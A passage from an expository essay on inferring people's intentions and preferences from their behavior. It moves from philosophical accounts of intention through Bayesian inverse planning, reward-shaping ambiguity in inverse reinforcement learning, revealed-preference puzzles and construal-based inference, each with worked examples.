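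Whether the formal definition agrees with Bennett depends on how we model Terror Bomber's choice. Suppose he values the enemy losing heart at 10 and the flight at −1, and cares about nothing else. The raid is then worth 9 to him. Here are three models.

| Model | Value of staying at home if the children are certain to die | Does he intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| The raid kills the children, and their deaths make the enemy lose heart. There is no separate variable for seeming dead. | 10 | Yes |
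| The raid kills the children, their deaths make them seem dead, and this makes the enemy lose heart. | 10 | Yes |
| The raid kills the children and also makes them seem dead. Only the seeming makes the enemy lose heart. | 0 | No |

In the third model, the raid directly makes the children seem dead, so holding their deaths in place does not produce that appearance. Because Terror Bomber would still have to fly, the deaths count as a side effect. The bombs, the children and the pilot's movements can be the same in all three models.

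Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already met this problem in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it around a loop of side track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If their model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person at the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If they combine the two variables into one, the person intends the man's death. They accept that intention depends on the model in this way, and suggest that the combined variable is appropriate when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

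The counterfactual test therefore separates only outcomes that the modeler has already represented as separate variables, and its result also depends on which of them the modeler has connected with arrows. A critic of Bennett can reply that Terror Bomber can make the children seem dead only by killing them, so their deaths are a step in his plan, as in the second model. Bennett can answer that one explosion causes both the deaths and the appearance of death. More observation of the raid would not settle this. The best guide is how the pilot himself connects the raid with the surrender, which is Anscombe's order of means and ends, and the modeler has to know this before drawing the diagram.

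### Descriptions that always come true together

We can at least imagine that the children seem dead but are alive. For some pairs of descriptions, we cannot imagine one being true without the other, and adding variables will not help. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that a person can intend one thing without intending another that he knows to be equivalent to it. For example, a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment agrees to a treatment that lowers the chance to 50 percent. He intends to have a 50 percent chance of saving his teeth but not to have a 50 percent chance of losing them, although he knows that he cannot have one without the other.

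Their most useful example for an observer is a ticket clerk. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13) because the person who sent her gave her only that number. The clerk knows that this is the only train that leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. He intends to give her a ticket for train (2;13), but he does not intend to give her a ticket for a train that leaves from platform 2, or one that leaves at 13:00, since the platform and time are irrelevant to his task. A counterfactual test on the ticket cannot separate these descriptions, because nobody can hold fixed that she has a ticket for the 13:00 from platform 2 while leaving open whether she has a ticket for train (2;13).

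Khaitovich and Özgün's solution is to make intention relative to the *decision problem* that the agent is trying to solve. In their logic, an agent in situation w intends that α when

R(w) ⊆ ⟦α⟧ and f(w) ∈ s(α)

Here R(w) contains the possible situations in which the agent gets what he intends, and ⟦α⟧ contains those in which α is true. The first part of the condition requires α to be true whenever the agent gets what he intends. f(w) is the problem he is solving, and s(α) contains the problems that α would at least partly solve. The clerk's problem is which numbered ticket to take from the pile. "She gets a ticket for train (2;13)" solves it, but "she gets a ticket for a 13:00 train" does not, even though both will be true. The logic still requires a clerk to be consistent. He cannot intend something both to happen and not to happen, and if he intends two things separately, he intends them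 together.

This approach comes closer than the counterfactual test to what Anscombe meant by "under a description", since it can distinguish descriptions that are true in exactly the same situations. But the logic takes the agent's decision problem as given and provides no method for inferring it from behavior. An observer who saw only the ticket pass across the counter could not work out the clerk's decision problem, while one who had heard the customer ask for train (2;13) would have a good idea of what the clerk was trying to do.

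## How a learner infers goals from trajectories, and what it cannot settle

A learner that has only a trajectory must start from a list of goals the demonstrator might have. It can then work out how probable the recorded moves would be under each goal, and use Bayes' rule to turn the results into probabilities for the goals. This method is called *Bayesian inverse planning* because it works back from actions to a goal, the reverse of what a planner does.

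### The algorithm

The learner represents each possible goal by a reward function R and takes four steps.

1. It gives each candidate a *prior* probability P(R), which is how likely that goal seemed before the demonstrator did anything.
2. It runs a *planner* on each candidate. The planner takes a reward function and a model of how moves change the state, and returns π_R, the policy of an agent with that reward function.
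3. It calculates the *likelihood* of the trajectory under each candidate by multiplying together the probabilities that π_R gives to the recorded moves.
4. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. These are the *posterior* probabilities.

For states s₁, s₂, … and moves a₁, a₂, …, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

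P(R | trajectory) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × …

The pump may have a worn valve, so some strokes bring up no water. Such failures are equally probable under every candidate goal, so they cancel when the learner compares the goals.

If the planner always chose the best move, a single slip by the demonstrator would have probability zero under his true goal and would eliminate it. Most learners therefore assume that people choose better moves more often, but not always:

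π_R(a | s) = exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s, b))

Here Q_R(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after making move a in state s, and the sum runs over all the moves b available in that state. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better move. If one of two moves is worth 1 point more than the other, the agent chooses it by about 7.4 to 1 when β is 2, but only 1.6 to 1 when β is 0.5. β therefore provides the allowance for mistakes that the detective with the shopping list needed. With a high β, the learner treats a tub of margarine in the basket as strong evidence that the shopper wanted margarine, while a lower β makes the learner consider it more likely that the shopper picked it up by mistake.

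### Dots in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) developed the method as a theory of how people work out one another's goals. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid with a wall in the middle and three possible goals marked A, B and C. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model's planner gave the dot a small penalty for every step until it reached its goal, so the dot would usually take a short path.

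In the most revealing trials, the wall had a gap. Goal A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, and a dot heading for B would have had a shorter path through the gap. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest steps fit both goals equally well. When the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same movements. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference, because participants seemed to consider what the dot would have done if it had been heading for B.

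In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched a dot make up to four complete trips and then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | New path |
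|---|---|---|---|
| It is one fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It may change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model in the last row does almost no planning, yet it came within 0.01 of the best model in the first experiment. The evidence for inverse planning therefore comes mainly from the trials with a gap and from the third experiment. In the third experiment, participants who had seen a dot bend its path through the same spot from several starting points expected it to pass through that spot again.

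These correlations measure only agreement with human judgment, because the dots had no real goals against which to check accuracy. The experiments are good evidence that people reason roughly as the algorithm does in simple mazes, but they cannot show that either would correctly identify a real person's goal. Participants also had an easier task than the observer at the pump, because the experimenters told them they were watching purposeful agents and, in the first two experiments, labeled the possible goals.

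Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals fit any behavior, since a goal with enough stops along the way can match any path exactly. Their model therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, so it infers a stop only when that stop explains a large or repeated detour. This prior cannot distinguish between two equally simple rewards that predict exactly the same behavior.

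### The turn or the destination

Suppose a driver leaves home each morning and can turn left toward the bakery or right toward the market. One hypothesis, the *destination reward*, gives him 3 points for being at the bakery and 1 for being at the market. Another, the *turning reward*, gives him 3 points for turning left and 1 for turning right, and nothing for where he ends up. On both hypotheses, a left turn is worth 2 points more than a right turn. With β at 1, both predict that he will turn left on 88 percent of mornings, so observing more mornings will not help us distinguish the two hypotheses.

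Computer scientists call the relation between these two rewards *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward r to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the move might lead to. The *discount factor* γ shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it. For the driver, let γ be 1, and let the potential be −3 at the bakery, −1 at the market, and 0 at home and once the trip is over. Turning left then gains 3 points and being at the bakery loses 3, which changes the destination reward into the turning reward.

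Shaping does not change behavior because the added terms cancel. Over a whole trajectory they sum to Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂) + γΦ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₃) and so on, which leaves only Φ(s₁). An agent cannot choose where he starts, so every policy gains the same amount. The argument also works for an agent who makes mistakes, because his choices depend only on the differences in value between moves, and shaping raises the value of every move in a state by the same Φ(s), as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

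Two reward functions give the noisy agent the same policy in every state only if they differ by shaping. Kang traces this theorem to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people's choices over time, and to a 2021 paper by Haoyang Cao and colleagues on inverse reinforcement learning. The theorem holds however much data the learner has, and even when the learner knows exactly how moves change the state and how the agent discounts the future.

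A learner that has only trajectories faces a further gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to continuous states and moves, and show that two rewards produce the same trajectories exactly when

r₂ − r₁ = (a shaping term) + n

where n is zero wherever the demonstrator goes and can be anything elsewhere. Their demonstrator makes every available move with some probability, so the places he never goes are those he cannot reach. If the man at the pump is locked in the yard, his behavior is no evidence of how he values anything that could happen only in the street. Places that he could easily reach but rarely visits are different, because his staying away is some evidence that he doesn't value being there.

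Shaping can move reward along Anscombe's series from means to end. Asked why he is turning left, the driver would answer "to get to the bakery" on one hypothesis and "I like turning left" on the other. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) give an extreme case in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, where the reward for each move is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator makes it. The driver would get about −0.13 for turning left and −2.13 for turning right, which again differ by 2. This reward fits any noisy policy perfectly, but it implies only that the driver values doing what he usually does.

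### When shaping is harmless

If the environment stays the same, it doesn't matter which of these rewards the learner settles on, because they all give the demonstrator the same policy. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies is also the same under each of these rewards, since shaping adds the same constant to both policies' values.

Shaping also does no harm when an option disappears and the remaining moves lead where they always did, but it can cause wrong predictions when a move starts to lead somewhere else. Suppose the council reroutes the roads so that a left turn leads to the market and a right turn to the bakery. A driver who wants bread will now usually turn right, but a learner that has stored the turning reward, with 3 points for a left turn, will predict that he still usually turns left.

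The difference lies in how the learner stores the shaping term. The formula for r̃ contains an average over next states, and that average depends on the road layout. If the learner calculates the average once and stores the result as a fixed score for each move, it builds the old layout into the wants it attributes to the driver. If it stores a rule that adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) for whatever state the move actually leads to, the terms cancel on any layout. With this rule, the learner would give 3 points to any turn that leads to the bakery and would correctly predict the driver's right turns after the change.

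Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, which they call the *anchor action*. In a model of what shoppers buy, they might give buying nothing a reward of 0. Kang shows that the other rewards then follow from the policy. He calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because for any behavior the model allows, some reward with that anchor fits it. But the anchor affects predictions about a new environment. If the learner sets the rewards for turning right and for whatever the driver does on arrival to 0, it will infer that turning left is worth 2 points and being at the bakery is worth nothing. An anchor is therefore safe to use under new dynamics only if its payoff is known rather than assumed.

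The learner can instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. It must then attribute the value to the destinations, and it will conclude that the bakery is worth 2 points more than the market. Kang examines a method of this kind, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the learner's imitation of them. The method recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, each move has only one possible result, the demonstrator's travels connect and cover the states well enough, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. The assumption about states also doesn't fit some real people, such as a driver who takes the coast road because he likes driving on it.

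### Features that always go together

A different ambiguity arises when two features have had the same value wherever the learner has seen the demonstrator. Suppose every liter that reaches the tank carries one unit of poison. Suppose also that the learner considers rewards of the form

w₁ × (liters in the tank) + w₂ × (units of poison in the tank)

The two features are equal in every recorded state, so the man's behavior depends only on w₁ + w₂. He may care only about water, with weights 1 and 0, or only about poison, with weights 0 and 1. He may also value water highly and dislike the poison, with weights 5 and −4. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the general rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features. An observer cannot detect a change in the weights from behavior if, in the states the demonstrator visits, the change only adds shaping to the reward or leaves it the same.

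An anchor action won't help here. The destination and turning rewards place value at different points along a single chain of means and ends, but water and poison are different ends, and someone who wants one will act differently from someone who wants the other once the two are separated. To tell which the man wants, the learner needs to see how he acts then, for example after someone fits the filter that removes the poison. Until then, the learner has to rely on its prior.

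If Ruth takes a ladder to her friend Sam's house, she may be keeping a promise to bring it, helping Sam clean his gutters, or clearing space in her garage. Before seeing the trip, the learner gives these goals probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each goal would lead her to make the trip with probability 0.9, which allows for a flat tire or a forgotten errand. Multiplying the three probabilities by 0.9 gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and dividing these by their sum, 0.9, gives the original probabilities again. Seeing the trip therefore doesn't help the learner work out which of the three goals Ruth has.

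Now suppose Ruth learns before setting out that someone has already cleaned the gutters, though Sam still expects the ladder. If she wanted to help with the gutters, she would probably stay at home, so the learner gives the trip a probability of only 0.1 under that goal. The probability is still 0.9 under each of the other two. The products are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.18, which add up to 0.66.

| Ruth's goal | Prior | Probability of the trip, gutters dirty | Posterior if she goes | Probability of the trip, gutters done | Posterior if she goes |
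|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her promise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Help with the gutters | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Clear her garage | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

This trip nearly rules out the gutters, but the odds of the promise against the garage stay at 5 to 2 because both goals made the trip equally likely. Suppose a neighbor had also offered to take the ladder that morning, so that the probability of her going to Sam's would be only 0.1 if her goal were to clear the garage. If she then went to Sam's, the probability that her goal was to keep the promise would rise to 0.90, leaving 0.06 for the gutters and 0.04 for the garage.

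Staying at home would also have been informative. With the gutters done and no offer from the neighbor, it would have raised the probability that she had meant to help with the gutters from 0.3 to about 0.79.

The learner is running a counterfactual test and using Bayes' rule to score the result. The calculation assumes that Ruth knows the gutters are done, since she acts on the situation as she sees it. It also assumes that the learner has a record of the promise, which it could not get from observing the ladder on Saturday morning. Finally, it treats the three goals as alternatives, although Ruth may have set out for all three reasons at once, as Alice did when she gave to charity. To allow for this, the learner would have to add the combinations to its list of goals and give each a prior.

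### What several environments add

Changes in the environment can also help with shaping. Before the council reroutes the roads, the driver turns left on 88 percent of mornings, so turning left and being at the bakery are together worth 2 points more to him than turning right and being at the market. Suppose the change means that a right turn now leads to the bakery and a left turn to the market, and he turns right on 88 percent of mornings. Then turning right and being at the bakery are together worth 2 points more than turning left and being at the market. Both can be true only if he is indifferent between the turns and values the bakery 2 points above the market. If he had instead started turning left and right equally often, he would value the bakery 1 point above the market and the left turn 1 point above the right.

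In general, two rewards that fit the behavior in both environments must differ by a shaping term in each:

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = Φ₁(s) − γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γE₂[Φ₂(s′)]

E₁ and E₂ are the averages over next states in the two environments. The potentials must satisfy this equation for every state and move. If the environments differ enough, only constant potentials satisfy it, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

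Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can choose which environments to observe behavior in. If the learner can also choose where each move leads, a few experiments are enough to recover the reward as fully as behavior can reveal it. In the more realistic case where the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, they showed that picking whichever experiment seems most informative next works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

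Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In 2022, Paul Rolland and colleagues gave an exact test for whether two environments differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from their transition probabilities. The test assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that passing it does not guarantee good predictions in new environments when the learner has only a sample of trajectories. Two environments can pass the test and still be so similar that small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the inferred reward.

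Their 2026 paper shows how quickly estimates improve with more trajectories from a single environment. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. But this measure of error ignores differences in the weights that don't affect behavior. Observing a thousand more afternoons at the pump would improve the estimate of w₁ + w₂ but would not help to divide that sum between water and poison.

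Some ambiguities remain however many environments the learner observes. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, so behavior alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. If all the water in every environment is poisoned in the same proportion, seeing many pumps does not help the learner. No environment can separate descriptions that must be true together, such as the clerk's ticket for train (2;13) and a ticket for the 13:00 from platform 2. The method also assumes that the demonstrator's reward function stays the same. If a driver wants bread on weekdays and vegetables on Saturdays, a learner that attributes the difference between his Friday and Saturday trips to the roads will be wrong.

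All of these results also assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's planner. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without this knowledge the learner cannot determine the reward from behavior alone. A driver who always goes to the bakery may like the bakery and plan well. He may also hate the bakery and plan so badly that he always chooses what is worst for him, or he may want nothing and simply follow a fixed routine. Each combination of planner and reward predicts the same behavior in every environment, so no further observation can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that choosing the simplest combination does not solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any that fits the behavior. The learner therefore needs some assumption about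 people's planning errors, which it cannot get from behavior alone.

### Is it enough to predict?

A critic may reply that the learner doesn't need to know what the driver wants. If it can predict his next turn, or copy him well enough to drive his car, it doesn't matter whether he likes bread or left turns. Engineers often take this approach, called *imitation learning*, and fit a policy to the recorded moves without inferring a reward.

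The reply is right as long as circumstances stay the same. Every reward consistent with the evidence then gives the same policy, so choosing among them does not improve the prediction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy directly is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward can be the logarithm of any policy under consideration.

An inferred reward can be useful even when its meaning is unsettled. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. As long as the roads stay much the same, this improvement doesn't depend on which of the equivalent rewards the model found.

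When an option disappears, imitation does worse than planning with an inferred reward. Suppose that on 80 percent of trips a driver heads for a junction by the river rather than taking the ring road. At the junction he crosses the bridge 90 percent of the time and otherwise takes a slow road along the bank. The bridge then closes, and he hears about it before leaving home. A learner that copies his first turn will still head for the river on 80 percent of trips. A learner that has the map can do better, even with the uninformative reward of van der Laan and colleagues, the logarithm of the driver's own choice probabilities. When it plans again without the bridge, the junction loses value because the remaining road accounts for only a tenth of his usual choices there. With γ at 1, the odds of heading for the river fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1, or about 29 percent. The reward doesn't show why he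 liked the bridge, but planning with it takes into account that he went to the junction mainly to cross it.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, warn that a neural network that is accurate at each junction may still produce routes that never reach the destination, or predict the wrong detours when a road closes. They add that an inferred reward may also reproduce current behavior but poorly predict how people will respond to a toll or a closure. They find that transport researchers have little evidence so far from actual interventions, or from models moved to a new road network.

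It is hard to predict how people will respond to an unprecedented change without some account of what they want. Rawat and Rust note that prediction without preferences can work if past policies varied enough to show how people respond. Denmark had long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past data could not show directly what a large tax cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted and used those estimates to calculate how they would respond to other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. These results come from the estimated model rather than an actual reform, so they depend on the model's assumptions about people's preferences.

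The same is true of Ruth. On the day the gutters are done, a learner that only imitates her past Saturdays will give the trip a probability of 0.9. The learner with priors of 0.5 for the promise, 0.3 for the gutters and 0.2 for the garage will give it 0.66, and one with priors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would give it 0.42. All three made the same prediction for every earlier Saturday.

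## How the person saw the choice

Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, many economists have inferred people's *revealed preferences* from their choices, long before computer scientists made similar inferences. If a person takes an apple when she could have had a banana, they conclude that she prefers the apple. The method works only if her choices are consistent. Suppose she takes the apple from a bowl that also holds a banana and a coconut. She should still take the apple when the coconut is gone, because losing a fruit she did not want gives her no reason to change her mind. If she takes the banana instead, no ranking of the three fruits accounts for both choices.

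### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gave an example of a sensible person who seems to make this mistake. At a dinner party, the fruit basket reaches a guest with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but she takes nothing because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking this apple and z taking the second apple. If C stands for what she chooses from a set of options, then

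C({x, y}) = x

C({x, y, z}) = y

An economist who lists the person's options this way must conclude from the first choice that the person prefers taking nothing to taking the apple, and from the second that the person prefers taking the apple to taking nothing.

The contradiction disappears if the economist replaces "taking the apple" with two descriptions. With one apple in the basket, the person would be taking the last apple. With two, she would be taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. She most prefers taking an apple and leaving one, then taking nothing, then taking the last apple, and this ranking fits both choices. Her arm would make the same movement in either case, but she objects to it only under the description "taking the last apple".

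Sen concludes that the idea of a purely internal test of consistency is confused. Nobody can tell whether a list of choices is consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar puzzle in 1957. In one version, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign that the cook is skilled enough to be trusted with a steak. His choices follow the same pattern as the guest's for a different reason. The longer menu changes what he believes about the steak, while the second apple changes what the guest would be doing by taking the first. On a night without frog's legs, an observer could separate the two explanations by telling the diner that the cook is excellent.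 The diner would then order the steak, whereas praising the last apple would not make it less rude to take.

### Descriptions that fit anything

If an economist can always remove a contradiction by describing the options more finely, the method no longer tests anything. Suppose the diner chooses from chicken, steak and frog's legs. There are three menus with two dishes and one with all three, so he could make his four choices in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only 6 of these patterns fit a ranking of the three dishes. Now let the description of each dish include the menu, as in "steak from a menu with frog's legs". Each option then appears on exactly one menu, so his choice from one menu can never conflict with his choice from another. All 24 patterns now fit a ranking, but none of these rankings predicts what he will order from a new menu.

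The same problem arises in machine learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that she values an apple more than an orange. If the learner can assign values to whole sequences of purchases, another explanation is that she values this sequence at 1 and every other sequence at 0.

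The British philosopher John Broome pressed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice. Offered Rome or a mountaineering trip, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. But offered mountaineering or staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His choices go in a circle. Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home, one after turning down Rome and one after turning down the mountains. From best to worst, he ranks

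home (Rome refused), Rome, mountaineering, home (mountains refused)

and this ranking has no circle in it. But nobody can offer Maurice a choice between the two ways of staying at home, since each exists only when he is refusing a different trip. An observer can infer how he compares them from his other choices only by assuming that his preferences are consistent, which is the point in question.

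Broome distinguishes two outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is arguably such a difference, so Maurice may treat cowardly and non-cowardly ways of staying at home as separate outcomes. Rudeness is another, so the guest may distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two. If Maurice had pointed only to the blue envelope in which the invitation to Rome came, Broome would count staying at home as a single outcome, and Maurice's preferences would be inconsistent.

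This remedy creates a problem for a view that many philosophers and economists hold, which Broome calls *moderate Humeanism*, after David Hume. It says that reason can require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another but cannot criticize any single preference. Broome argues that the view is unstable, because we have to decide which preferences are reasonable before we can check for consistency. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision already includes everything relevant to the agent, so whether that description is legitimate falls outside the theory.

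Broome asks when preferences are rational, while the observer wants to know what this person was doing. Suppose a superstitious guest never takes the thirteenth biscuit from a tin. Under Broome's rule, the thirteenth biscuit is the same outcome as the twelfth, so an observer who follows the rule will see only an inconsistent eater. To understand him, she has to use the distinctions that matter to him, including silly ones. She could still use Broome's rule to set her priors, because people care about rudeness more often than about the color of an envelope.

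### The properties that matter to the chooser

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a model that keeps track of these distinctions. They start from a complaint Anscombe might have shared, that "because I preferred it" is a poor answer when we ask someone why she chose teaching over banking. A better answer is that she saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, and banking as a way to make money and support the economic status quo. Their earlier paper, *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), derived preferences from a person's motivating reasons and the weight she gives to combinations of them. The later model adds the effect of the situation in which she chooses.

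The model describes an agent by two things. The first is a function M, which gives the set of properties that matter to the agent in each context K. The second is a ranking of sets of properties, which stays the same across contexts. If F(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, the agent sees the option as

x_K = F(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which leaves only the properties that matter. The agent then chooses an option whose x_K ranks highest. A shopper may see one yoghurt as "low-fat and fruit-flavored", and never notice whether its label has an odd number of letters.

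A property can belong to the option itself, such as being low-fat, to the context, such as music playing in the shop, or to the relation between the two, such as being the last apple in the basket. Dietrich and List use all three kinds in an example with four guests and a basket of fruit. Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and only then considers size. Coco takes anything until he smells chocolate, which makes him hungry, and then he takes the largest fruit. William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then as greedy as Bonnie. The table shows what each guest takes from a basket with two small apples and one big banana, before and after the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

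| Guest | What matters to the guest | Without the pear | With the pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | The banana | The banana |
| Pauline | Politeness and size | An apple | An apple |
| Coco | Nothing, or size if there is chocolate | Any of the three | The banana |
| William | Politeness and size, or only size if there is chocolate | An apple | The banana |

William's case shows how the model avoids fitting every pattern of choice. An observer may say that politeness matters to him at one basket but not at another only if she can point to a difference between the contexts, which here is the chocolate. Dietrich and List also warn against treating every logically possible property as a candidate. If each pairing of a fruit and a basket had its own property, the model would again fit any pattern of choice.

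The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing this model, builds the properties into the options from the start, which might seem simpler. His alternatives specify everything that matters to the agent, including whether taking a biscuit would be polite. Dietrich and List reply that an observer doesn't know in advance how the agent sees the options, and can infer this only after watching some choices. She can see which fruit William takes, but she has to infer that politeness matters to him to explain his choice. The same slice of cake can also be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, and calling it two slices would hide that only its surroundings have changed.

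The model also helps with prediction. An observer who has concluded that Pauline cares about politeness can predict that she will leave the last slice of cake, which a ranking of fruits could not predict. To reach that conclusion, the observer needs to see her choose from baskets that distinguish politeness from taste. If Pauline passes over the last banana and takes one of two small apples, she may just prefer apples. If the basket held a second big banana, she would take a banana if she had only been polite, but still take an apple if she prefers apples.

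Even then, the observer can learn from the choices which property the guest responds to, but not how the guest describes it. In the model, "polite" means only that the fruit is not the last of its kind. Another guest might avoid the last banana because she suspects that everyone before her examined it and put it back. She will make the same choices as Pauline from any basket that has passed around the table. If the host brings out a fresh basket with a single banana, the suspicious guest will take it and Pauline will not. But the observer would think of this test only if she had already considered suspicion as an explanation, and she would have to add a property to her list for whether other people had already handled the fruit.

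### The way through to the bakery

The learners in the previous section all knew how each move would change the state, and they assumed that the demonstrator knew this too. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop that assumption. They use the term *construal* for the simplified picture of a situation that a person uses to plan. The idea comes from research by Mark Ho and colleagues on how people save effort by leaving out details. A pedestrian whose construal leaves out a bike lane may stand in it, and an observer who assumes that he knows about the lane might conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him.

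Their main example is a woman looking for coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant and will walk any distance to reach it. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she can enter only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers fast food.

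The remedy is to infer the reward function and the construal together. Let T be the true rule for how moves change the state, and T̃ the rule that the demonstrator uses when planning. Inverse planning then works as before, except that each candidate is a combination of a reward and a construal:

P(R, T̃ | trajectory) ∝ P(R, T̃) × π_{R,T̃}(a₁ | s₁) × π_{R,T̃}(a₂ | s₂) × …

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose the learner initially thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer the bakery or the restaurant, and equally likely to know or not know that such buildings are unlocked. She goes to the place she prefers with probability 0.95 if she thinks she can reach it, and to the other place with probability 0.95 if she thinks she can't. The learner watches her in three neighborhoods. The bakery is in a closed courtyard in the first and third, and on an open street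 in the second. The table shows the probability that she prefers the bakery, first for a learner that assumes she knows about the doors and then for one that infers both her preference and her construal.

| What the learner has seen | Assuming she knows | Inferring her construal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bakery in a courtyard, she goes to the restaurant | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Bakery on the street, she goes to the bakery | 0.50 | 0.91 |
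| Bakery in a courtyard, she goes to the restaurant | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The first learner counts two visits to the restaurant against one to the bakery and ends up 95 percent sure of the wrong answer. The second takes into account that she goes to the restaurant only when the bakery is behind a building, and it becomes 95 percent sure that she doesn't know about the doors. The trip on the open street provides most of the evidence, because her ignorance of the doors makes no difference there.

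Rane and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind on three grids. Each grid had a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of dark blue squares. Some blocks contained light blue squares, called notches, that a traveler could pass through. The simulated demonstrators preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, which made four scenarios of three trips each. In the hardest scenario, the demonstrator preferred pink but did not understand notches, and only one of the three grids had a route to the pink goal that avoided them. The learner that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that this demonstrator preferred yellow. The learner that also inferred construals got the answer right, and it did about as well as the simpler learner in the scenarios where the demonstrator understood notches.

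They then showed replays of the same trips to 100 people. For each scenario, participants judged two statements true or false: that the traveler realized people could walk through notches, and that the traveler preferred the pink goal. The proportions who judged the preference correctly were as follows.

| | Traveler prefers pink | Traveler prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Understands notches | 0.99 | 0.98 |
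| Does not understand notches | 0.70 | 0.98 |

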